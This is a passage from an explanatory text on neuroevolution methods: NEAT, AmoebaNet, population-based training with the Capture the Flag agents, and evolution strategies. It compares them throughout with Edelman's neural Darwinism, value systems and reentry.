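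The score comes from outside. In the harder pole task, a network could have kept the poles up by shaking the cart rapidly, without working out how they were moving. Gruau and colleagues had therefore designed a fitness score that penalises shaking:

F = 0.1f₁ + 0.9f₂

The first part of the score, f₁, is the fraction of 1,000 time steps for which the poles stay up. The second, f₂, is zero if they fall within 100 steps, and otherwise 0.75 divided by the total movement and displacement of the cart and long pole over roughly the last 100 steps. The scoring program therefore uses speeds that the network never receives. Unlike Darwin III, a NEAT network contains no circuit that registers whether it is doing well. According to *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), much neuroevolution research still evaluates networks against fairly explicit objectives.

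NEAT copies the best network in each species with more than five networks into the next generation unchanged, and fills the other places with mutated or crossed copies. The best network therefore survives even if its altered copies perform worse, a safeguard that Edelman's neuronal groups lack.

The networks do not signal each other while balancing their poles, and affect one another only afterwards, when the program divides fitness and offspring among them. In some other experiments, networks compete directly and each one's moves affect what its opponent senses, but they remain separate, like the nervous systems of two fighting animals.

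NEAT is therefore a form of population selection, like evolution among animals, with no somatic selection inside each network. It also leaves out development. A NEAT genome lists every connection, so the same genome always produces the same network, without the individual variation of Edelman's primary repertoires. Standard NEAT also lacks the changeable connections that a network would need to learn during its life (*Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents*, 2026). Other researchers have evolved networks that keep changing while they run.

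### Neuroevolution today

More than two hundred later methods build on NEAT, according to *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a chapter of a textbook by Risi, Tang, Ha and Miikkulainen (announced in Miikkulainen, 2025, *neuroevolution book*). The chapter recommends small evolved networks for making decisions rather than predicting from large datasets, and for cases where data or computing hardware is limited. It also argues that these networks are easier to explain, because every addition has a purpose that can in principle be traced through the network's evolution. The XOR results give some reason for caution about this, since the average solution had more than twice as many hidden nodes as it needed.

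*Learning Dark Souls Combat Through Pixel Input With Neuroevolution* (2025) applies NEAT to fights in a video game, with the screen image as input. *Reinforcement learning of a biflagellate model microswimmer* (2025) uses it in physics, to control a simulated microscopic swimmer with two whip-like tails. NEAT has also become much faster. Its networks differ in shape, which makes them hard to process together on graphics chips. In *TensorNEAT*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) padded them to a common size and reported speeds up to 500 times those of a widely used older program.

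Gradient descent usually works better when an engineer can calculate how each weight affects the error. In the textbook chapter's single-run comparison on handwritten digits, a small network trained by gradient descent classified 98.9% of the test images correctly. The best evolutionary method reached 98.1%, and a simple genetic algorithm reached 82.4%. All of these methods adjusted only the weights.

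NEAT is also hard to scale, because a genome that lists every connection is impractical for modern deep networks, according to *TRON* (2026). HyperNEAT instead evolves a small network that calculates the weight of each connection in a larger network from the positions of the neurons it joins. Earlier studies cited in *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) found that HyperNEAT can do poorly on some large problems, including Atari games, and on tasks where similar situations call for very different actions. Another approach is to evolve only the architecture and train the weights by gradient descent.

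## AmoebaNet: evolving architectures that are then trained by gradient descent

AmoebaNet is an image classifier with an evolved architecture and weights trained by gradient descent. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues at Google Brain introduced it in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018), when evolved image classifiers were still less accurate than hand-designed ones. An AmoebaNet genome describes only two small modules, rather than every connection as a NEAT genome does, and a fixed plan repeats these modules to make the whole network.

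### The search space

Architecture search is the automated search for good network designs, and the search space is the set of designs the program can consider. Real and colleagues used an existing space in which every network is a stack of modules called cells. Normal cells preserve the size of the image, and reduction cells shrink it. Within a network, all cells of the same type share one design. Evolution produces these two designs, while the engineers decide how many cells to stack and how wide to make them.

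A cell receives the outputs of the two cells before it, called states 0 and 1. It then builds five more states, each time taking two existing states, applying an operation to each and adding the results. Most of the eight possible operations are convolutions, which slide small grids of weights across the image to detect patterns. Others replace each small patch with its average or maximum, which is called pooling, and one leaves the state unchanged. For example, a cell might average-pool state 0, max-pool state 1 and add the results to make state 2. The next step can use any of these three states. Finally, the cell joins all the unused states to form its output.

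Multiplying the choices gives about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to specify the two cells, although many of these describe the same network.

### Removing the oldest

The program starts with 100 random designs. It trains each network for 25 passes through a set of small photographs called CIFAR-10, then measures its fitness as its accuracy on 5,000 images withheld from training. After that, it repeats the following cycle:

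1. Draw 25 networks at random from the population. The same network can come up more than once.
2. Copy the design of the most accurate one and mutate the copy.
3. Train the new network from random weights, measure its accuracy and add it to the population.
4. Remove the oldest network.

Choosing the best of a random sample as the parent is called tournament selection. The best network in the population has about a 22% chance of appearing in each sample, and it becomes the parent whenever it appears. If it remained the best for its whole life of 100 cycles, it would have about 22 children. A network in the middle of the ranking would almost certainly have none.

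One kind of mutation gives an operation a different input state, provided this doesn't create a loop. Another replaces the operation itself. In 5% of cycles, the program copies the design unchanged. It never combines two parents' designs.

The usual form of tournament selection removes the worst network in the sample. Real and colleagues removed the oldest instead because training is noisy. A design that usually reaches 90% accuracy might once reach 92% by luck. If the program removed the worst network, this one could stay for the whole experiment and have many mediocre descendants. When the program removes the oldest, the network is gone after 100 cycles. Its design can last longer only through descendants that train again from scratch, and most of them will score about 90%, so the rule favours designs that train well repeatedly.

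Real and colleagues offered this explanation as a conjecture. They tested it on a toy problem where noisy scores were the only difficulty, and removing the oldest did work better. It also helped in most of their small image experiments. The drawback is that a good design no longer stays safely in the population while the program tries altered copies of it, and has 100 cycles to leave descendants. In NEAT, the best networks in the larger species are kept from one generation to the next.

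### The results in 2018

Real and colleagues compared evolution with random search and reinforcement learning. In their version of reinforcement learning, a separate network called a controller generates designs and is rewarded for their accuracy. They ran each method five times, with the same training code and 20,000 networks per run. Each run used 450 graphics processors for about a week.

Evolution improved faster than reinforcement learning at first, reaching half its final accuracy in roughly half the time. By the end the two methods were about equally accurate, and both did better than random search. The evolved networks needed less computation than those from reinforcement learning. Real and colleagues cautioned that their findings might not extend to other search spaces and datasets. In smaller tests, evolution was at least as accurate as reinforcement learning on each of five combinations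 of three search spaces and three datasets.

They then enlarged the best evolved design, AmoebaNet-A, and trained it on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Network | Source of the design | Weights (millions) | Correct first guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyNet | people | 92.0 | 81.3% |
| NASNet-A | reinforcement learning | 88.9 | 82.7% |
| PNASNet-5 | another automated search | 86.1 | 82.9% |
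| AmoebaNet-A | evolution | 86.7 | 82.8% |
| AmoebaNet-A, enlarged | evolution | 469 | 83.9% |

The enlarged version of AmoebaNet-A set a record. At similar sizes, AmoebaNet-A beat the hand-designed network by 1.5 points but only matched networks found by other automated searches. The results are therefore stronger evidence for automated search over hand design than for evolution over other kinds of search.

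### Evolved architectures in 2025 and 2026

Engineers now use architecture search to design language models that run on phones. Liquid AI's prototype, *STAR* (2024), encoded each model as a string of numbers, chose parents by tournament and mutated the numbers. It scored models on how well they predicted text and how much memory they needed to store earlier text. The company's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) found that these scores didn't reliably predict a model's performance on useful tasks or its speed on a real device.

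To choose an architecture for its LFM2 models, Liquid AI trained candidates, tested them on more than 50 evaluations and timed them on a phone and a laptop. The search repeatedly selected architectures in which most layers used low-compute convolutions and a few used attention, which lets a model use information from earlier text. Liquid AI concluded that the choice of measurements mattered much more than the search method. It mentions evolution only in connection with *STAR*, so LFM2 is evidence for architecture search in general.

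*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) still uses Real and colleagues' algorithm by default. A language model first designs a network and proposes alternatives for its parts, then evolution searches the combinations. The full system beat published results on 11 of 17 tasks. But when random search replaced evolution on six tasks, each method did better on three. On a task with tiled images, random search reached an error of 11.28% after 160 designs, compared with 69.10% after 1,000 designs in an older search space, so the better search space clearly helped. Evolution may also have needed more than 160 designs to show an advantage, since each of Real and colleagues' runs tried 20,000.

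Other systems use language models to produce the mutations. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, had a language model rewrite the code of a parent chosen from the ten best designs so far. They calculated fitness as

F = ⅓[σ(Δloss) + σ(Δbenchmark) + J]

The first two terms measure improvement over DeltaNet, a human-designed baseline, in predicting text and on standard tests. The function σ limits the effect of very large gains. J is a score from 0 to 1 that another language model gives for qualities such as novelty and elegance.

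Their system ran 1,773 experiments on small models and enlarged the five most promising designs to 1.3 billion weights. The best averaged 52.01% across 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, both designed by people. One of the five averaged 51.11%, below Mamba2, so success in the small experiments didn't guarantee that a design would beat both at the larger size.

Mutation in this system is far from random. A language model classified about half of the design ideas as coming from a database of human research. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) also used language models as designers. They gave 11 agents 24 hours to explore combinations of basic components. The search produced 14 architectures, and the team extended the best designs to models with up to 3 billion weights.

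### What a child inherits

In Real and colleagues' experiments, a child inherits its parent's cell designs but none of its trained weights, so it has to learn to classify images starting from random weights. A NEAT child does inherit weights, but its parent did not learn them.

In Lamarckian inheritance, a parent passes on traits it acquired during its life. Biologists reject this as an account of evolution, but a program can imitate it by copying trained weights. In *Lamarckian Evolution of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Prellberg and Kramer (2018) found that doing so saved training time. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) describes earlier work by Real and other colleagues in which a child network received its parent's weights for every layer that the mutation had not changed. Population-based training also copies trained weights.

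Some programs use network morphisms, which change a network's architecture without changing its output, so that a child starts with its parent's abilities. *Efficient Multi-objective Neural Architecture Search via Lamarckian Evolution* (2018) used exact and approximate morphisms, and its results were worse when every child started from scratch.

Through the Baldwin effect, abilities that one generation learns may become instinctive in later ones. According to *How to Shift Bias*, this can happen without anything an animal learns altering its genes, although it can look Lamarckian. Suppose an animal needs 20 switches in its brain to be set correctly. There are more than a million possible settings, and evolution has almost nothing to guide it because getting 19 right is no better than getting none right. An animal born with 12 switches correct and the other 8 adjustable has only 256 settings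 to try during its life. If it finds the right one, it leaves more offspring, which inherit the 12 correct switches. Offspring born with 13 correct will usually learn faster.

Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated a problem of this kind. *Evolving Self-taught Neural Networks* (2019) recounts that learning and evolution together could find a solution that neither could find alone. *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* adds that learning takes time and involves mistakes, so selection may favour animals that need less of it.

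AmoebaNet shows only part of the Baldwin effect. The program scores each design after training, so designs that learn well have more offspring. But the genome contains no weights, so evolution can make a network's descendants better at learning to recognise a cat, but not able to recognise one without training. *Neuroevolution Arena* makes the related point that evolving some layers of a network while others learn does not by itself demonstrate a Baldwin effect.

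### Does the evolved cell supply a repertoire?

AmoebaNet's genome specifies a network's design but not its weights, so two networks with the same design start with different random weights and differ after training. The genes in Edelman's theory also leave details unspecified, whereas a NEAT genome includes the weights.

But a primary repertoire is a set of variant neuronal groups within each individual. Edelman and Gally add that it includes groups that differ in structure but function similarly.

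The repeated cells do not provide such a stock. One version of AmoebaNet-A has 18 normal cells with the same wiring, but each processes the output of earlier cells, so they are not alternative responses to the same signal.

The branches inside a cell are a more promising match for a primary repertoire, because different operations can process the same state. Evolution favoured cells with many branches leading directly to the output. But each cell has only ten operations, far fewer than the number of variants in a primary repertoire, and every normal cell has the same ten in the same arrangement.

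The closest match to neural Darwinism's neuronal groups is the set of filters in each convolution. Each filter is a small grid of weights with random starting values, and dozens of filters may process the same input. Training can then make one respond to edges and another to patches of colour. However, this variety comes from the random starting weights, which hand-designed networks have too. The units that use a filter also don't connect to one another as the neurons in a group do. Gradient descent adjusts all the filters to reduce an error calculated from human labels, without a value system.

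The population, which holds 100 networks at a time, contains more structural variants, but a network classifying a photograph can't use the other 99.

### What would favour reentry?

Real and colleagues didn't allow loops in their networks, so their experiments couldn't have produced reentry under any fitness score. *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026) notes that most evolutionary searches combine known parts within a human-defined space, so they can't reach mechanisms outside it. Its method lets a language model rewrite the code inside each block of a network whose units communicate in brief spikes. One resulting design, NeuroGate, changes its recurrent updates according to spiking activity. A signal's effect therefore depends on recent activity, but reentry also requires two populations that excite each other.

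Even if a search allowed loops, selection for accuracy would favour them only if they made networks more accurate. Natural selection has a similar limitation. Edelman and Gally point out that a brain's selective advantage appears only in the animal's motor output, and natural selection can't favour reentry unless it improves behaviour. AmoebaNet classifies still photographs well in a single pass, so reentry would offer little advantage on that task.

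More suitable tasks would test the functions that Edelman and Gally attribute to reentry, which include combining the senses, keeping information active after a stimulus has gone, settling conflicts between possible responses and timing a sequence of movements. For example, an engineer could briefly show a robot several objects, play a sound that identifies one, and score the robot on finding that object by touch in the dark.

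Success at such a task would not guarantee reentry, because evolution might find a simpler solution. NEAT, for example, needed only a loop on a single node to track how two poles were moving. Selecting for reentry would require tasks on which reentrant networks did better than networks with such shortcuts. Edelman and Gally report that researchers have rarely, if ever, identified reentry in an invertebrate. If invertebrates do lack it, much successful behaviour is possible without it. An engineer could instead reward a property of the network directly, as Edelman's group did when it selected graphs for complexity.

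How a genome encodes wiring also affects how easily evolution can find reentry. Edelman and Gally speculate that in the embryo, bundles of nerve fibres from one area of the cortex meet bundles growing the opposite way and follow them back to their source, connecting the two areas in both directions. If this is right, one inherited growth rule could create two-way tracts between many pairs of areas. Real and colleagues' mutations change one input or operation at a time, so even without the ban on loops, evolution would have had to assemble each two-way connection separately.

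## Population-based training and the Capture the Flag agents

Population-based training (PBT) copies neural networks while they are still learning. A network that scores badly replaces its weights with a copy of the trained weights of one that scores well, then continues learning. This makes the inheritance Lamarckian, unlike in AmoebaNet, where each child starts from random weights. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). Chrisantha Fernando, a co-author, had earlier argued that selection among Edelman's neuronal groups lacks copying.

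DeepMind later used PBT to train agents for Capture the Flag, a team video game. Selection acted on both the agents' weights and the rewards they learned from. These evolved rewards are closer to Edelman's value systems than the fitness scores in NEAT or AmoebaNet.

### The training loop

Hyperparameters are settings that control how a network learns, such as the learning rate, which determines how far gradient descent moves the weights at each step. Engineers often find good settings by training many networks side by side, each with different settings, or by training one network after another and adjusting the settings each time. Either way, they usually keep the settings constant during a run or change them on a simple schedule. But a learning rate that works well early in training may work poorly later. Population-based training (PBT) adjusts the settings during a single run.

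Each member of the population, or worker, is a network with its own weights and settings. It goes through the following cycle:

1. Train the network by gradient descent for a while.
2. Evaluate it on the measure that the engineers care about.
3. Compare its score with those of other workers. If it is doing badly, replace its weights and settings with those of a better worker. Jaderberg and colleagues call this step "exploit".
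4. After copying, change the settings slightly, for example by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2. This step is "explore".
5. Resume training from the copied weights.

In one version of the exploit step, a worker in the bottom 20% of the population copies a randomly chosen worker from the top 20%. Another version compares two workers' last ten scores, and the weaker worker copies the stronger one only if a statistical test shows a convincing difference.

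The measure in step 2 can differ from the one that gradient descent improves. For instance, translation researchers judge a system by its BLEU score, which measures how closely its output matches human translations. Gradient descent usually can't improve BLEU directly, but PBT can select for it.

Workers don't have to wait for each other, because they save their weights and scores in shared storage, where any other worker can read them. A population-based training run therefore takes about as long as training one network, although it needs enough hardware to train the whole population.

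### Two workers with half the task each

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrated PBT with a problem that has only two parameters, θ₀ and θ₁. The aim is to maximise

Q = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²)

The best possible score is 1.2, when both parameters are zero. The workers can measure Q, but they don't know its formula. They have to use gradient descent on a substitute:

Q̂ = 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²)

Here h₀ and h₁ are a worker's settings. Worker A has the settings (1, 0), so its training shrinks θ₀ and leaves θ₁ unchanged. Worker B has (0, 1) and does the opposite. Both start at (0.9, 0.9), where Q is −0.42. Without copying, A would eventually reach (0, 0.9) and B would reach (0.9, 0). Each would then score 1.2 − 0.81, or 0.39.

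In this example, each training step shrinks the relevant parameter by 20%. Every four steps, the weaker worker copies the other's parameters but keeps its own settings. If their scores are tied, B copies A.

| Steps | Worker A | A's score | Worker B | B's score | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.90, 0.90) | −0.42 | (0.90, 0.90) | −0.42 | none |
| 4 | (0.37, 0.90) | 0.25 | (0.90, 0.37) | 0.25 | B copies A |
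| 8 | (0.15, 0.90) | 0.37 | (0.37, 0.37) | 0.93 | A copies B |
| 12 | (0.15, 0.37) | 1.04 | (0.37, 0.15) | 1.04 | B copies A |
| 16 | (0.06, 0.37) | 1.06 | (0.15, 0.15) | 1.15 | A copies B |

By step 8, B's score is well above 0.39 because B inherited A's reduction in θ₀ and then reduced θ₁. The scores continue to approach 1.2, although neither worker's settings describe the whole task.

If B had copied A's settings too, both workers would have kept shrinking θ₀, and neither could have passed 0.39 until its settings changed. The explore step makes such changes. In Jaderberg and colleagues' version of this problem, the workers also perturbed their settings slightly, but most of the improvement came from copying.

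### The results in 2017

The first tests covered reinforcement learning, translation and image generation. In reinforcement learning, a network takes actions, and training makes those that lead to reward more likely. For image generation, the team used generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The team judged the images by their Inception score, which is calculated using an image classifier.

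| Task | Workers | Measure | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 levels in a 3D world | 40 | % of human performance | 93 | 106 |
| Four Atari games | 80 | % of human performance | 147 | 181 |
| Six StarCraft II exercises | 30 | % of human performance | 36 | 39 |
| English to German translation | 32 | BLEU | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation | 45 | Inception score | 6.45 | 6.89 |

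The game experiments compared PBT with a random search that used the same number of workers. The translation baseline was harder to beat because its settings came from extensive hand tuning and automated search. PBT improved on it only slightly, and the network was small and not among the best translation systems of the time.

For translation, PBT found a learning-rate schedule much like the one engineers had designed. The rate started low, rose about a thousandfold and then gradually fell. PBT also varied the rates of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. These rates rose almost tenfold, returned to their starting values and slowly rose again, a pattern that engineers would be unlikely to try.

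### What the copying contributes

Jaderberg and colleagues tested which parts of PBT mattered by training populations of 20 workers on four of the 3D levels. Full PBT beat random search on all four. Copying only weights beat random search on two levels, and copying only settings beat it on one, so PBT worked best when workers copied both. The team also trained networks using the settings that PBT had reached by the end of a run, keeping those settings constant. These networks did worse than full PBT, so part of the benefit came from changing the settings over time.

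Copying weights also spreads lucky discoveries. An agent exploring a maze may happen to find the goal and learn from it, and workers that copy its weights gain that knowledge too. In the AmoebaNet experiments, by contrast, lucky scores were mostly a problem.

PBT's drawback is that it is greedy, favouring whatever works best at the moment. It may overwrite a worker whose settings produce slow gains before that worker can overtake one that improves quickly and then stalls. In the Atari and image-generation runs that the team traced, every final network descended from the same initial one. Some rival lineages survived for a long time, so PBT had explored alternatives. On Atari, populations of ten or fewer gave more variable and sometimes poorer results, while populations of 20 to 40 were enough for consistent improvements.

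### PBT in 2025 and 2026

Researchers were still working on greediness in 2025. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) adds restarts and cites a paper on greediness published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that February. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) runs selection at more than one frequency.

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) write in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* that few researchers have used PBT for the later stages of training language models. They applied it to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. This is a natural use for PBT because engineers now choose from many interacting settings, and a bad choice can make training collapse.

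Xu and colleagues trained eight copies of a model with 4 billion weights on logic puzzles. Each copy trained on four graphics processors for 66 hours. The researchers compared these copies with eight independent runs that had the same resources.

| Puzzles solved in the final fifth of training | Independent runs | PBT without changes to settings | Full PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tuned starting settings, average | 75.4% | 77.7% | 77.6% |
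| Well-tuned starting settings, best member | 78.0% | 77.8% | 78.1% |
| Poor starting settings, average | 40.9% | 70.1% | 76.4% |
| Poor starting settings, best member | 45.9% | 70.5% | 76.7% |

With good starting settings on these puzzles, PBT raised the population's average, but its best member was barely better than the best independent run, so an engineer who needs only one model would have gained little from it. The best member here is the one with the highest validation score, since an engineer choosing a model would not use the test results. With poor starting settings, copying prevented most of the collapse, and changing the settings improved the results further. The gap between PBT and independent training was larger on the other three tasks, which included operating simulated apps. However, each comparison used a single PBT population. Because its eight members copied from each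 other, their similar scores do not show how much the result would vary if the experiment were repeated.

Xu and colleagues also changed the method to suit language models. Some settings make a training step much slower, so they compared workers after equal running times. They found that replacing weights too often reduced diversity. Their program therefore copies weights only when a worker is far behind, and changes just the settings when the gap is smaller.

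### Training agents for Capture the Flag

The Capture the Flag project appeared in *Science* as *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019). An earlier preprint, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), gives many details of the training.

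The game is a modified version of Quake III Arena. Two teams try to take each other's flag and carry it back to their own base. Tagging an opponent sends them back to base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. The team that captures more flags in five minutes wins. The map's layout changes from game to game, so an agent can't succeed by memorising it.

DeepMind trained 30 agents together, each with its own network. An agent received an image of 84 by 84 pixels and chose an action 15 times a second. For each training game, the program drew four agents from the population, favouring those of similar skill, and divided them into two teams. Each agent played about 450,000 games during training.

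Winning is a poor reward for learning because it comes only after an agent has taken 4,500 actions. The training program also discounted future rewards by 1% per step. At 15 steps a second, a reward lost half its weight in about 4.6 seconds, so a victory would give almost no credit to anything an agent did in the first minute. In DeepMind's tests, agents rewarded only for the result learned nothing.

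More frequent rewards can guide learning, but somebody has to decide how much each event is worth. Quake awards points for some events, such as 6 for capturing a flag and 1 for picking it up, but these points are designed for a scoreboard and may not be the best guide to winning. DeepMind instead gave each agent its own table of internal rewards and let selection adjust the values.

### How selection set the rewards

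The table has an entry for each of 13 events. They include picking up the flag, being tagged while carrying it, tagging an opponent, and having the other team capture a flag. Reinforcement learning changes the agent's weights to increase

E[Σ γᵗ w(ρₜ)]

where ρₜ is the event at step t, w gives its value in the agent's table, and γ is 0.99, which applies the 1% discount. E is the average over many games.

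Suppose one agent's table gives 2 for picking up the flag and −0.5 for being tagged with it, while another's gives 0.5 and −2. Both agents grab the flag and are tagged on the way home. Ignoring the discount, the first agent's reward is 1.5 and the second's is −1.5. Training will tend to make the first agent try this again and the second avoid it. The tables therefore lead the agents to learn different strategies, but they do not determine which strategy wins more games.

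PBT then compares the agents by their chances of winning. From the results of training games, the program calculates an Elo rating for each agent, as in chess. It adds the ratings of teammates, and estimates the chance that one team beats another as

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference between the teams' totals. If one agent has a rating 100 points higher than another's, a team of two copies of it leads by 200 points and has about a 76% chance of winning.

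If an agent compares badly enough with a randomly chosen rival, it takes the rival's weights, reward table and training settings. The program then has a 5% chance of changing the inherited values by 20% up or down. If it decides separately for each of the 13 rewards, about half of the copies will keep the table unchanged. The agent then plays 1,000 games before any further changes, to give it time to learn.

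*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) treats PBT in general as this sort of two-level problem, with gradient descent at the lower level and selection of settings at the upper level. In Capture the Flag, the lower level increases an agent's internal reward, and the upper level increases its chance of winning.

The designers limited what selection could change. They decided in advance which events were good or bad by giving each event's value a positive or negative sign, and they set its initial size to a random number between 0.1 and 10. Later changes only multiplied these values by positive numbers, so the signs stayed the same. For example, selection could change how heavily conceding a flag was penalized, but it could not turn the penalty into a reward.

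Within these limits, the rewards changed considerably. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a flag both doubled. Agents also defended their base more towards the end, as the higher penalty would encourage. But a reward table spreads together with the weights of the network that used it, so a table could become common because it accompanied a strong player, even if its values were no better than earlier ones.

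### Testing the evolved rewards

Comparing the agent with other versions of it gives better evidence. DeepMind had pairs of agents play a version of the game without opponents and counted the flags each pair collected.

| Agent | Flags per game |
|---|---|
| Trained against copies of itself, with Quake's points | 9 |
| Trained in a population with PBT, with Quake's points | 14 |
| Trained with PBT and evolved rewards | 23 |
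| The same, with a network that works at two speeds | 37 |

With the same type of network, evolved rewards raised the total from 14 to 23. The two-speed network, which the designers had chosen, added even more. This test measures navigation and cooperation but not defence. The complete agent also did better than the reduced versions in tournaments of the full game.

Forty people who had played first-person video games took part in tournaments with the agents. Players did not know whether their teammates and opponents were human. Pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than other humans.

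Part of the agents' advantage was physical. They hit 80% of their targets and reacted to a new opponent in about 258 milliseconds, compared with 48% and 559 milliseconds for humans. They still won more often than humans when DeepMind reduced their accuracy to a human level. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) also describes agents trained with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, against which strong human players won 21% of their games.

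Two professional games testers played a fixed pair of agents on a single map and studied the routes the agents preferred. After six hours, they could win consistently by avoiding those routes. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of games. The agents had learned to play flexibly on unfamiliar maps, but their weights no longer changed, so they could not learn to counter the testers' strategy as another human team might have.

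### Ackley and Littman's evolved evaluation network

The idea of evolving an agent's learning signal long predates the Capture the Flag agents. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether simulated creatures could learn when natural selection was the only feedback. No engineer scored the creatures, and they left descendants only if they survived long enough to reproduce.

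Each creature inherited the starting weights of two networks. An action network selected what the creature did, and an evaluation network rated how good its current situation was. Learning changed the action network to make a response more likely if the evaluation rose afterward and less likely if it fell. The evaluation network stayed the same throughout the creature's life.

Suppose a mutation causes an evaluation network to give a higher value to scenes with food nearby. The creature still has to learn how to reach food, but movements that bring it closer now raise the evaluation, so it learns to repeat them. If it lives longer and reproduces more as a result, its descendants inherit the same preference. A creature whose evaluation network gives a high value to predators learns to approach them just as readily, and probably dies young.

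Ackley and Littman found that populations that both learned and evolved survived better than those that did only one. *Survival Dynamics Of Neural And Programmatic Policies In Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* later rebuilt their simulated world and ran 4,000 trials, and its results suggest that the combination is not always better. Some agents used neural networks, and others used lists of rules that learning could adjust. Rule-based agents that only learned survived about 74 steps longer on average than neural agents that both learned and evolved. The agents differed in design as well as in whether they evolved, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evolution, but it shows that a suitable design can matter more than evolution.

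### Where the parallel with value systems holds

The evolved evaluation network and the internal rewards resemble value systems because they affect what an individual learns from its own experience, whereas an ordinary fitness score affects which networks the program copies.

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argued that learning can help an animal adapt only if the animal has an innate way to evaluate its actions. For instance, many things that injure an animal are painful, so it learns to avoid them. They called this innate way of evaluating actions a "motivation system" and thought it must evolve together with the behaviour it evaluates. The motivation system plays much the same role as the inherited values in Edelman's theory.

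In all these cases, as in Darwin III, values constrain learning without specifying the right behaviour. An agent highly rewarded for capturing a flag must still learn how to get through a maze. Agents with the same rewards may learn different ways to obtain them.

Selection also shaped the values of the Capture the Flag agents, whereas Edelman's team built Darwin III's values by hand. DeepMind's designers chose which events counted and whether each was good or bad, but PBT adjusted how much each event mattered according to which agents won. Ackley and Littman left more to evolution, which could shape an evaluation network to treat almost any visible situation as good or bad.

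Their evaluation network is also a better match for an inherited value system because it was part of the creature and stayed fixed while the action network learned. In Capture the Flag, the reward table is part of the training program. The agent's network receives its previous reward as an input but does not calculate the reward itself. When the program copies an agent, the copy gets both its values and its skills, whereas a newborn animal inherits its parents' basic values but has to learn most of its skills.

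### Where the parallel fails

Training adjusts the Capture the Flag agents' weights by gradient descent to increase expected reward. The agents have no repertoire of competing neuronal groups for a value signal to select among.

Reinforcement learning involves another kind of variation and selection. An agent chooses partly at random among 540 combinations of movements, and those followed by more reward than expected become more likely. As in Darwin III, whose early eye movements were also varied, nobody has to supply the correct action. But the variants in Capture the Flag are actions, all produced by one network, and a single update may change weights throughout that network.

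The agents also learned from calculated errors, unlike a creature guided by Edelman's value systems. Their networks predicted future rewards as well as choosing actions, and training adjusted the weights to reduce the difference between the predictions and what happened. Some of the targets came from the agent's own experience rather than from human labels, so DeepMind's system depended less on an outside teacher than AmoebaNet did.

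Ackley and Littman's creatures have the same limitation. Their evaluation network is a good model of inherited values, but it trains a single action network, without selecting among groups of neurons.

### The five questions

| Question | Population-based training | Capture the Flag agents |
|---|---|---|
| What varies? | Weights and training settings | Weights, training settings and internal rewards |
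| Are the variants separate networks? | Yes | Yes |
| What judges them? | A score that the engineers choose | The chance of winning against other agents; internal rewards guide learning |
| How does success carry on? | Copying trained weights and settings, followed by more learning | The same, with rewards copied too |
| Do the variants signal each other while acting? | No | They see and respond to each other in the game, but have no direct connections |

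Both systems combine selection across a population with learning inside each network, but that learning is not somatic selection in Edelman's sense. In Capture the Flag, an agent's success also depends on the rest of the population, much as an animal's reproductive success can depend on its competitors. As its rivals improve, the agent has to play better to keep the same chance of winning.

The agents' teamwork isn't reentry, because neurons in different agents do not excite each other through two-way connections. When one agent follows a teammate, light and movement in the simulated world carry information between them, as they would between two people.

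The two-speed network inside each agent is a more plausible candidate. Its fast part updates at every step and its slow part every 5 to 20 steps, and each receives signals from the other. They are therefore two populations of units that influence each other while the agent acts, unlike the single-node loops that NEAT evolved for balancing poles.

Whether this counts as reentry depends on how strictly one applies Edelman's definition. The exchange is only between two fixed parts, and the slow part does not use the fast part's signals between its own updates. During training, the program penalises the fast part when its estimate departs from the slow part's prediction. This gives the signals something like a target, which Edelman associated with feedback rather than reentry. Either way, DeepMind's designers built the two-way connections before training began. PBT adjusted how often the slow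 part updated, and learning set the strengths of the connections, but neither could add or remove them.

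## Evolution strategies applied to large language models

A modern evolution strategy trains one neural network by testing many slightly altered copies of it. The program makes each copy by adding random noise to the network's weights, then scores the copies on a task. It moves the original weights towards the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly, and discards every copy. No copy has descendants of its own, whereas in population-based training a strong network's weights replace those of a weak one.

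Since 2025, engineers have used evolution strategies to fine-tune large language models, that is, to train a finished model further for a particular purpose. Other researchers use evolution strategies to find learning rules instead of weights.

### One update by hand

The update used for language models is

θ′ = θ + (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ, where Zᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/s

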